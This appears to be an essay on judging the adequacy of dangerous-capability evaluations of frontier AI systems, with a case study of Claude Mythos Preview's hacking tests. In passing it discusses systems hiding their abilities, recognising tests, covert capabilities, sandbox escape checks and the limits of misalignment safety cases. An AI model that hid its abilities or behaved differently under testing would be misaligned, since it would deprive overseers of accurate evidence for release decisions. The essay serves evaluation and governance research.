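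Evaluators of AI have nothing like the weather record to derive weights from, so their choices are more arbitrary. Sha and Zhao tried random weightings of the six leaderboard scores and found that the top system changed 38% of the time. The system that led under equal weights came 441st in mathematics. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) similarly warns that a plain average is misleading when benchmarks overlap. An index is still useful for tracking a trend, as the Cyber-ECI does for hacking, because errors in the weights matter less if the weights and tests stay the same from year to year. When a saturated test has to be replaced, evaluators should run the old and new tests together on several systems, so that they don't mistake the effect of switching tests for a change in the systems.

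Kaur's analysis suggests that it is better to weight a test by how well it separates dangerous systems from safe ones than by how often it produces dangerous behaviour. If a red team gets a harmful result from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail on a safe system as on a dangerous one. If it instead gets a harmful result from 85% of safe systems, perhaps because it counts trivial answers as harmful, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail on a safe system, so its failure is much weaker evidence of safety.

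The highest credible result is the natural choice for ruling out a capability, because the developer wants to show that no realistic user could cross the limit. Low results from weaker methods do not count against it. A result is credible if the evaluators have read the records of the successful runs, excluded leaked answers and scoring faults, and used no more resources than the users of concern would have.

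Results that bear on different steps of an argument are better reported separately. For example, averaging a virology score with a laboratory completion rate would be meaningless. Separate reporting also lets different readers use different results, but a developer can then easily emphasise whichever result favours release. The developer should therefore say before testing which result it will use to decide each question.

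| Method | To rule a capability out | To rule it in | To track a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Unsuitable, because weak tests pull it down | Unsuitable, because failures elsewhere do not cancel a real success | Suitable if the tests and settings stay the same |
| Weighted index | Useful only as a first screen | Weak, because a high index may not include the dangerous task | Usually the best choice |
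| Highest credible result | The best choice, with a margin for better elicitation | Suitable once someone has reproduced the result | Misleading if the number of tests or the effort changes |
| Separate reporting | Needed when the argument has several steps | Needed to show which task the system performed | Useful for explaining a change in the index |

### The highest result and false alarms

The main objection to relying on the highest result is that it may be the highest by luck. Suppose 15 evaluations estimate the same success rate, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will exceed the true rate by about 8.7 points on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the excess falls to about 5.5 points. A developer that always uses the highest result will therefore overstate capability more as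 it runs more tests, which could discourage it from testing.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each of the 15 evaluations has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating danger, and their errors are independent, about 54% of harmless systems (1 − 0.95^15) would fail because of at least one false alarm.

Reproducing the result removes most of these errors. If an alarm counts only when a second run on new tasks confirms it, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25% for each evaluation and about 4% across all 15. The second run has to be able to fail for different reasons, since repeating a test with a broken scoring rule would repeat the mistake. Requiring confirmation also makes it more likely that a real capability is missed, because a test that detects one 90% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 81% of the time.

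A developer can limit that downside by imposing reversible precautions after the first alarm and waiting for confirmation before declaring that the system has crossed a threshold. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with Astra, with monitoring in August and a firm finding in September. If the second run doesn't confirm the alarm, the developer should investigate why the results differ before lifting the precautions, because the second run may be the one that was wrong.

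The treatment of the hot models is consistent with this approach, because it depended on the purpose. Scientists gave the highest results less weight when they wanted a best estimate of future warming, since an overestimate is then as much a mistake as an underestimate. They kept the hot models for planning against disasters, which is closer to what a developer does when ruling out a dangerous capability. The developer has a further reason to take high results seriously, because an AI system seldom completes a difficult attack by accident, whereas a climate model can easily be too hot.

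Sometimes one evaluator observes a dangerous result and another observes none. Kaur's calculations show that how to interpret this depends on the question. Suppose each evaluator tries 520 prompts, and one gets a single harmful output while the other gets none. If the question is whether the rate of harmful outputs is 1% or 0.5%, getting none favours the lower rate by about 14 to one. Getting one also favours the lower rate, by about seven to one, because a system with a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

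If the question is instead whether the system can produce the harmful output at all, the single success matters far more. If the evaluator can reproduce it and the procedure has a 5% chance of a false positive, the success favours, by 20 to one, the conclusion that the system can produce the output. If the output is rare, failing to find it is almost no evidence that the system can't produce it. The two evaluators' results are therefore compatible, and averaging them would answer neither question.

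### Where the comparison with climate ensembles fails

Climate models can disagree about warming because they all estimate the same quantity, in degrees. Capability tests often measure different quantities, such as the share of exercises solved, the number of steps completed in a network attack, or the ratio between two groups' success rates. A score of 60% on one test and 20% on another may therefore not be a disagreement, and the difference between them is not an ensemble spread as climate scientists use the term.

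Evaluators can sometimes convert results to a common unit. A time horizon puts tasks of different lengths on one scale, though it still depends on the choice of tasks. More often, evaluators have to work out what each result implies for the decision. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a criminal group could use a system to break into a defended company network. A 90% score on short exercises does not settle this, because the exercises are easier than the attack. Failure on an undefended network, even with a large budget, suggests that the system could not do it unaided. Comparing these implications shows that the two results are consistent and that the failure is more informative.

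Evaluators can also divide a question the way climate scientists do when they examine models at a fixed level of warming, which separates what a warmer world would be like from when it will arrive. Evaluators can ask what harm would follow if a system could carry out a certain attack, and ask separately whether it can. If experts agree on one question but disagree on the other, the developer will know which kind of evidence to fund.

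Evaluators also have more control over their ensembles than climate scientists do. A research centre takes years to build a new climate model, so scientists mostly have to accept what others contribute. An evaluator who has fifteen similar tests can commission a different kind. If the correlation between the fifteen tests' errors is 0.6, a sixteenth test of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent tests from 1.596 to 1.600. An equally precise test whose errors were unrelated to the others' would raise it to about 2.6, if weighted correctly.

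## Combining the evidence into a judgement of adequacy

After stating the decision, checking what the tests measure, estimating what they miss and examining where their results conflict, an evaluator needs to combine her findings into one verdict on whether the evaluation is adequate for the decision. It is adequate if people who use it to make that decision are very likely to get the right answer, and inadequate if she has good reason to think they are not. If the evidence doesn't establish either, its adequacy is unknown. The verdict is about the evaluation, so "inadequate" does not mean that the AI system is dangerous.

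Parker observes that scientists often leave this last step implicit. She suggests that two philosophical accounts of evidence, the Bayesian and the error-statistical, might help guide it. AI developers have also begun to use safety cases, a method from safety engineering.

### Informal weighing

In informal weighing, someone reads all the findings and forms an overall view. Parker sees a loosely Bayesian version of this in Baumberger and colleagues' article on climate projections. In that version, each finding raises or lowers confidence in a model, but nobody calculates by how much.

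Informal weighing of this kind can include evidence that fits no formula, such as a tester's remark that a system stopped one step short of success. However, two experts can read the same findings, reach opposite verdicts and never find out which point they disagreed on. They can also easily count three tests as three pieces of evidence when the tests share one flaw. Parker notes that evaluation need not always be stringent. Informal weighing is good enough for a small system that fails every easy test, but not for a frontier system near a threshold.

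### What a pass is worth

An evaluator can use Bayesian updating to weigh the evidence numerically. Before seeing the result, she estimates the probability that the system has crossed the threshold, which is called the prior. She then estimates how often a dangerous system would pass the test and how often a safe one would.

Suppose the prior is 20% and a safe system passes 90% of the time. A dangerous system passes 40% of the time, perhaps because the testers often fail to draw out its ability. Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 are dangerous and 80 of those pass, while 800 are safe and 720 of those pass. So 80 of the 800 systems that pass are dangerous:

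*P*(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%.

If a better test lets only 5% of dangerous systems through, 10 of the 730 systems that pass are dangerous, or about 1.4%.

These figures can be compared with the limits from the cost example, where release was justified below about 17% if a wrongful release was 5 times as bad as a needless delay, and below about 2% if it was 50 times as bad.

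| Share of dangerous systems that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Verdict at the 17% limit | Verdict at the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | Adequate | Inadequate |
| 5% | 1.4% | Adequate | Adequate |

A pass on the weaker test is adequate for the decision with the 17% limit but not for the one with the 2% limit, although the system, the test and the score are the same. The test is still useful at the 17% limit, because the prior of 20% is above that limit and release would have been blocked without the test. A test must let through fewer than about 7% of dangerous systems to meet the 2% limit, but could let through almost 72% and still meet the 17% limit.

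The evaluator's evidence about validity and elicitation affects the share of dangerous systems she expects to pass. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that elicitation failed completely, in which case any dangerous system would pass. For the better test, the share of dangerous systems that pass rises from 5% to 14.5% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), and a pass now leaves a 3.9% probability of danger. Running more tests with the same elicitation would not remove the risk that elicitation failed. Even if the tests caught every dangerous system whenever elicitation worked, a tenth of dangerous systems would pass them all, and the probability of danger could not fall below about 2.4%.

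Her findings about disagreement matter when she combines several results. If the weaker test's errors are independent between runs, a second pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 4.7%, a third to 2.1% and a fourth to about 1%. If the same systems would pass every time, the probability stays at 10%.

The main objection to this method is that nobody knows the prior. If it is 50%, a pass on the better test leaves 5.3%, above the 2% limit. If it is 5%, a pass on the weaker test leaves 2.3%, which is almost low enough. A developer that wants to release a system can get the answer it wants by assuming a low prior, so it should publish the result for several priors and explain which one it used. Results for the previous system and the trend since then are a reasonable starting point for choosing the prior.

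The share of dangerous systems that pass is also hard to estimate, because evaluators have few systems they know to be dangerous. Systems with deliberately hidden abilities, like those in Taylor and colleagues' game, are an imperfect substitute.

Suppose the evaluator knows only that the share is between 5% and 40%. The test is adequate at the 17% limit for any figure in that range, but its adequacy at the 2% limit is unknown. A strict Bayesian would average over the uncertainty instead of calling the adequacy unknown. If 5% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 22.5%, the risk remaining after a pass is 5.9%, and the developer should not release at the 2% limit. Calling the adequacy unknown leads to the same decision for now, but it also shows the developer that learning more about the test could change the verdict.

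### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's error-statistical approach doesn't use a prior. Its criterion is whether a claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have counted against the claim if the claim were false. In the example, the claim is that the system is below the threshold. A dangerous system would fail the better test 95% of the time, so that test is fairly severe. It would fail the weaker test only 60% of the time, so a pass on that test supports the claim much less. The upper bounds on success rates after a run of failures rest on the same reasoning.

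This approach prevents a low prior from making up for a weak test. When the prior is 5% and a pass on the weaker test leaves a 2.3% probability of danger, most of the reassurance comes from the prior. But severity alone cannot settle a release decision, since with a prior of 50%, even a pass on the better test leaves the probability above the 2% limit. An evaluator can use both methods by first requiring a severe test, then checking that the probability of danger is below the limit for every reasonable prior.

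### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, divided into claims with evidence for each. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses this structure to argue that the risk from misalignment in its systems is low. The first of its eight main claims is that the systems are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern known misalignment, unnoticed misalignment, and safeguards. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its systems may recognise tests more often than it believes.

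A reader who disagrees with a safety case can point to the claim she doubts, which is difficult with an informal judgement. But dividing an argument into claims does not show how strongly they support the conclusion together. Anthropic's third claim is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four subclaims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if the four kinds of evidence are fairly independent. If all four assume that a misaligned system would reveal itself under testing, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

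Doubts also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several claims all being true. The argument from a virology score to a real attack had five steps. If each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

For a frontier system near a threshold, the best approach is probably to write a safety case, use Bayesian calculations for the steps that have usable numbers, and make sure the test the case relies on most is severe.

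### Stating the assumptions

Whatever the method, the verdict depends on assumptions that a developer can leave unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend these assumptions, and identifies three for existing systems.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Could a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive threat modelling | Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps for misuse, though less easily against governments; much harder for a system acting on its own, which might notice routes that people do not |
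| Valid proxy tasks | A system that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous one | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for a system acting on its own, which might succeed by inhuman methods |
| Adequate elicitation | Evaluators drew out the system's ability | Perhaps for misuse, if evaluators have more access than users; unclear for a system acting on its own |

Developers that use today's tests to warn of danger from future systems need seven more assumptions. Evaluators must have foreseen the threats from the next systems. A simpler ability must always appear before the dangerous one, and evaluators must be able to elicit and measure that simpler ability. Enough time must pass between the two for someone to act. Evaluators must also track everything that makes systems more capable, and use this to make accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can yet rigorously justify assuming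 that the simpler ability will always appear first, or that there will be enough time to act.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, outside experts would review the justifications, and development of high-risk systems would stop unless the experts judged that the assumptions very probably held. Barnett and Thiergart also believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so their proposal would halt a great deal of frontier development. That goes further than a judgement of adequacy requires, because different decisions need different assumptions. A developer that publishes a system's weights because its tests found nothing depends on all three assumptions in the table, but one that releases a system behind safeguards that would be strong enough even if the system were dangerous does not need to assume that elicitation was adequate. Every decision can follow Barnett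 and Thiergart's more modest rule that, without justified assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a system's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

Reporting standards now cover some of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out one for question sets in chemistry and biology, drawn up with advice from 23 experts. Developers following it should state which results would rule a capability in or out, which version of the model they tested, and how they elicited its performance. They should also state what would falsify their conclusions, whether they registered this beforehand, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they should show it to an independent body and include that body's statement. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer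 could meet every item while describing an inadequate evaluation.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with this standard and found room for improvement in all of them. None did well at giving examples of test material or a detailed list of elicitation conditions. Without that list, outsiders cannot estimate the elicitation gap.

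*Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds questions about evaluations that a developer ran but did not report. Leaving out these results can make the Bayesian calculation misleading. If a developer runs the weaker test four times on a dangerous system, with independent errors, the chance of at least one pass is 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). A reader who sees only one pass would believe the probability of danger had fallen to 10%.

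### When adequacy is unknown

A developer that cannot tell whether its evaluation is adequate can act as though the system had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its policy at the time required these safeguards for systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons of mass destruction.

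Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It had clearly ruled the ability out for every earlier system, but said it could no longer do so, and it described the safeguards as precautionary and provisional. They included filters that checked requests and answers for help with such weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the weights. Anthropic did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4, so the same evidence was adequate for ruling out the higher threshold but not the lower one.

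The decision was sensible because unnecessary filters would annoy some legitimate users until Anthropic removed them, whereas missing filters might contribute to an attack. But once safeguards are added as a precaution, the case for safety depends on them, and someone has to judge whether they are adequate. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to tell whether biological safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as systems improve.

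The developer can also make a weaker claim, as long as it still supports the decision. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks in the hope of quickly finding an upper bound on the system's ability. It could not get one from these tasks, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. It instead drew the weaker conclusion that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

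Improving the test is worthwhile when it could change what the developer does. If the share of dangerous systems that pass fell from 40% to 20%, a system that passed would still have a 5.3% probability of being dangerous. That exceeds the 2% limit, so the developer still could not release it.

Delay is the remaining option and the most expensive commercially. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when evidence is this uncertain, but Calvin's complaint is serious because, without a commitment, the company decides whether to delay at the moment when delay would be most expensive.

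### When the verdict expires

A verdict should come with a list of events that would cancel it. The list should include the events that call for a retest, such as a new version or better tools, and any discovery that undermines a premise, such as leaked test questions or a reliable way around the filters.

A judgement of adequacy may also no longer hold when the decision changes, even if the system stays the same. Suppose a developer releases a system to a few hundred vetted customers, relying on a test that is adequate at the 17% limit. If the developer later opens the system to everyone, a wrongful release becomes much worse, so the limit falls and the old result may be inadequate.

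Developers do not necessarily need a new argument for every system. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also covered future systems within a specified scope. This saves work, but the scope must include only systems for which the argument's premises still hold. For instance, if the argument depends on a system being unable to hide its abilities, it should not cover a system that has measurably improved at hiding them, regardless of that system's name.

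### Who judges

A developer knows its system better than anyone else, but also has the most to gain from a favourable verdict. Outsiders have less at stake but often lack the access they need to judge the system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They believe these match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which does not say what the standards mean in practice.

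| Level | Access to the system | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a new system that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some of the internals, such as the probabilities the system gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | See everything inside the system, and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a deployment decision that depends on the result |

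AL1 can be enough to rule a capability in, but ruling one out near a threshold usually requires AL3, because the evaluator may have to retrain the system. Many dangerous capability evaluations would also qualify for AL3 under Charnock and colleagues' description, because deployment decisions depend on them.

Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was too little to design new tasks, correct faults and run everything again. Deeper access could expose trade secrets and take up the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both problems with measures other industries use, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

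METR's review of Anthropic's August safety case shows what an outside reviewer can contribute even with limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and it was published on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because the systems had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In Parker's terms, the assessment probably succeeded this time without being reliable.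 The same methods might lead to the same conclusion about a more capable system for which it was false.

Whether METR is independent enough for this role is disputed. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers give evaluators such as METR continuing, employee-like access, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is nothing like a bank supervisor. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their systems, and Gyges traces some of its funding to a charity whose main donors invested in Anthropic. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time.

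The ties and the funding are conflicts of interest, but they do not prove that any particular review is biased, and the bluntness of the October review is some evidence against favouritism. Gyges treats the power to withdraw access as the least of the objections, but it may be the hardest to answer. An evaluator that fears exclusion might soften its findings, and readers could not tell. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI systems for biological risks, promises to say publicly when its access was insufficient and never to accept funding that depends on its results. These rules address the funding, but only a law or a binding contract could protect an evaluator's access.

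Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views instead of trusting an evaluator's judgement. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the argument about standards. Everyone could also see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. Cotra adds that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims about loss-of-control risk, because companies' claims are too vague to verify.

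If the evidence were public, an evaluator's independence would matter less, though readers still would not see what the evaluator was never shown. Commercial secrecy also limits how much evidence can be made public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore know to be careful, but they cannot check the conclusions for themselves.

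### Choosing an easy purpose afterwards

Critics can object that a standard relative to purpose lets a developer wait for the result and then choose a purpose that the result satisfies, and Parker's definitions do not forbid this. In the example, a pass that leaves a 10% probability of danger is inadequate if a wrongful release is 50 times as bad as a needless delay. The developer could make the evaluation adequate just by deciding afterwards that a wrongful release is only 8 times as bad, which raises the limit to 11%.

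The developer should set the purpose, the cost ratio and the failing result before anyone runs the test. It can still change them later, but it must do so publicly and give reasons. This applies even when the plan has to stay private. *Evaluation Cards* mentions that evaluators can publish a hash (a short code computed from the text) of a private plan. A reviewer who later sees the plan can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the wording.

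Developers seem to do this rarely. Anthropic's current policy does not specify the deciding evaluations in advance, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often lack a measurable condition. McCaslin and colleagues criticize developers' reports for often omitting even basic details of method. Researchers sometimes do better. For example, Gupta and colleagues set numerical criteria for the plans in their trial of non-experts.

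Fixing the purpose in advance has limits too. A developer can register an easy purpose, so outsiders need to review the purpose and the cost ratio as well as the result. A system can also become too capable for the test to measure, as Mythos 5 did with METR's tasks, and the registered failing result may then no longer separate dangerous systems from safe ones. In that case, the developer should declare the evaluation's adequacy unknown rather than choose a new pass mark after seeing the scores.

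## The hacking evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an AI system, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release the system to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations included eleven partners, such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

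Anthropic could also have released the system to everyone with the safeguards it had at the time, or kept it for its own staff, who had been using an early version since February 24. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the restriction did not stem from that policy. So there was no written level of ability that Anthropic could compare the system with, or that outsiders can use to check the decision.

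Anthropic justified the restriction by claiming "a leap" in finding unreported flaws and in exploiting them, which means building working attacks that use them. It said the system had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

People have used the evidence about Mythos Preview to support three conclusions, which need different things from it.

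| Decision | What the evidence had to show |
|---|---|
| Restricting the first release (April) | Without stronger safeguards, general release could plausibly help many attackers |
| Claiming a leap in finding flaws (April) | The system finds many more serious flaws than earlier systems do with the same time and money |
| Releasing the related system Claude Fable 5 to everyone (June) | Safeguards would stop attackers from using the ability |

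### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic's older tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. It solved all 35 Cybench exercises that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. On CyberGym, where a system has to trigger a known flaw from a description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best.

A newer test was more revealing. Anthropic collected 50 groups of crashes from Firefox 147 and gave each system five attempts per group to turn them into working attacks. Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* reports 181 working attacks for Mythos Preview and two for Opus 4.6. These totals exaggerate the range of the system's skill, because almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the system started from, so the 250 attempts were far from independent. Anthropic then removed both flaws and ran the test again. Across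 the two versions, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably.

The test also left out some of the browser's defences. People tend to omit conditions like these when they repeat a result. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* gives the system's success rate at developing working exploits as 72.4%, which is exactly 181 out of 250, but does not mention Firefox or the missing defences.

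### What the British tests showed

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no AI system could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first system to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

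The system did not finish AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure provides little evidence of how skilled it is with that equipment.

AISI warned that the results are limited because the test networks had no active defenders. The results show that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them, but they do not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic's system card describes similar results from outside testing of an early version. That version also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain a program.

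Some early commentators claimed much more than this. In April, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described the system as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the description, pointing out that a system might find major flaws in a computer's software and still be unable to combine enough of them to break in.

### Epoch AI's index

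*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence. It combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, and compares new systems with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13), so its score in April was the one the trend predicted for November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was 3 months ahead (1 to 5).

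The intervals overlap, so the index alone is only moderate evidence that Mythos Preview was further ahead than GPT-5.5. If the errors in the two estimates were independent and roughly normal, the 4-month difference would have a 90% interval of about −1 to 9 months. The real interval is probably narrower, because both estimates use the same trend line and many of the same benchmarks, and shared errors cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

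The index also combines scores that evaluators obtained in different ways. Some benchmarks allow one attempt at each task, while others count a task as solved if any of eight or sixteen attempts succeeds. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a system exploits flaws, so the index is a poor measure of how well the system finds them.

Epoch AI's score of 100% for Mythos Preview on SCONE-bench, which it describes as a set of 405 flawed financial programs, looks like a mistake. Epoch AI based the score on a comment that the system had exploited every flaw tested. That comment appears to come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), where it refers to an updated version with only 12 programs. Succeeding on all 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. SCONE-bench is one of four benchmarks that Epoch AI credits with much of the improvement,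 so 7 months may be a little too high, but the other three also show large jumps.

### Why observers disagreed

In April and May, some observers argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that many of them were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its partners a stronger version, which AISI tested later and described in May.

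| | Early Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview as partners received it | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Finished Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The sceptics were right about the early version, which did no better than GPT-5.5 on either network. AISI's April results also came from that version, so they understated what the partners' version could do. The increase from three successes to six could be luck, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The results on Cooling Tower and on harder benchmarks make luck a less convincing explanation.

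The tests were also too easy to show the difference. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledge that no public benchmark for exploiting flaws was hard enough when the company announced Mythos Preview. Even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component, Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control with 21 of them. No other system did so with the standard agent software, though one did so twice with its own software. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's makers checked the records from their benchmark.

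Observers also meant different things by hacking ability. Epoch AI considers exploiting flaws the clearer advance, while IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites assessments that the most significant advance was in finding unknown flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark that measures how well AI systems find flaws in source code, so nobody could settle that part of the argument with a score.

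### What happened when people used it

Without a benchmark for finding flaws, the best evidence comes from organisations that searched their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded for 21 of these organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Spending on the search rose at the same time, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million in credits. If the number of flaws found is proportional to spending, an older system with 3.6 times the budget would have produced the same rise in May. Epoch AI also notes that earlier systems were already good at this work. The startup AISLE says that even some small open systems can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. But recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than it may seem.

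Firefox provides a better comparison because its developers changed their methods in stages. Wiblin estimates that they fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when they used new search software with Opus 4.6. In April they fixed 423, including 271 found with Mythos Preview. By this estimate, the software and Opus 4.6 together multiplied the monthly total by about 2.6, and Mythos Preview alone then found about four times that new total. Anthropic's comparison of two Firefox releases gives a factor of more than ten for Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6. Neither comparison holds the computing budget constant, so some of the improvement could be due to extra effort.

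According to the May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and serious. The system had therefore overrated the severity of more than a quarter of the flaws they checked. Anthropic projected from these results that the full list contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the unassessed ones are similar.

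The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other systems at finding flaws. He also finds it suspicious that so few of the reported flaws have been fixed, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. Developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by May. Anthropic replies that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun and that volunteers were overwhelmed. Slow repair is weak evidence about the system, because it depends mostly on the people doing the repairs. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because although Anthropic has published hashes of some undisclosed flaws, outsiders can't check them until it releases the details.

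The most sceptical assessment comes from the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data that experts and AI tools had already examined many times. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he says the first report listed five "confirmed" flaws, of which the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI describes the other four as false positives, but the maintainer counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had.

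This result is very different from the 90.6% in Anthropic's review. If each finding had a 90.6% chance of being valid, independently of the others, only about one in 2,800 reports with five findings would have at most one valid finding. Most likely, curl had few flaws left. Even a careful system will report a high share of false alarms in such a program. The curl result therefore shows that Mythos Preview was not much better than earlier tools on exceptionally well-examined code, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary software.

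### Restricting the first release

The evidence was adequate for restricting the first release. Anthropic only had to show that general release could plausibly help many attackers, and reproducible successes can show that. Its staff had watched the system find and exploit unknown flaws in real software, and AISI independently confirmed that it could take over a weakly defended network. The test networks had no defenders, which hardly matters for this decision because many real companies are poorly defended too.

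The decision did not depend on whether Mythos Preview was a leap over earlier systems. Wiblin argues that society should respond to what a system can do rather than to how far it surpasses the last one, and that if GPT-5.5 was equally good, there was more reason to worry. A false alarm would also have done only modest harm, because legitimate users waited about nine weeks for a system of the same class.

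Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", and a company can gain publicity by exaggerating how dangerous its product is. Outside tests therefore had to guard against exaggeration, rather than the understatement people usually worry about when a developer judges its own system. AISI's tests did this reasonably well.

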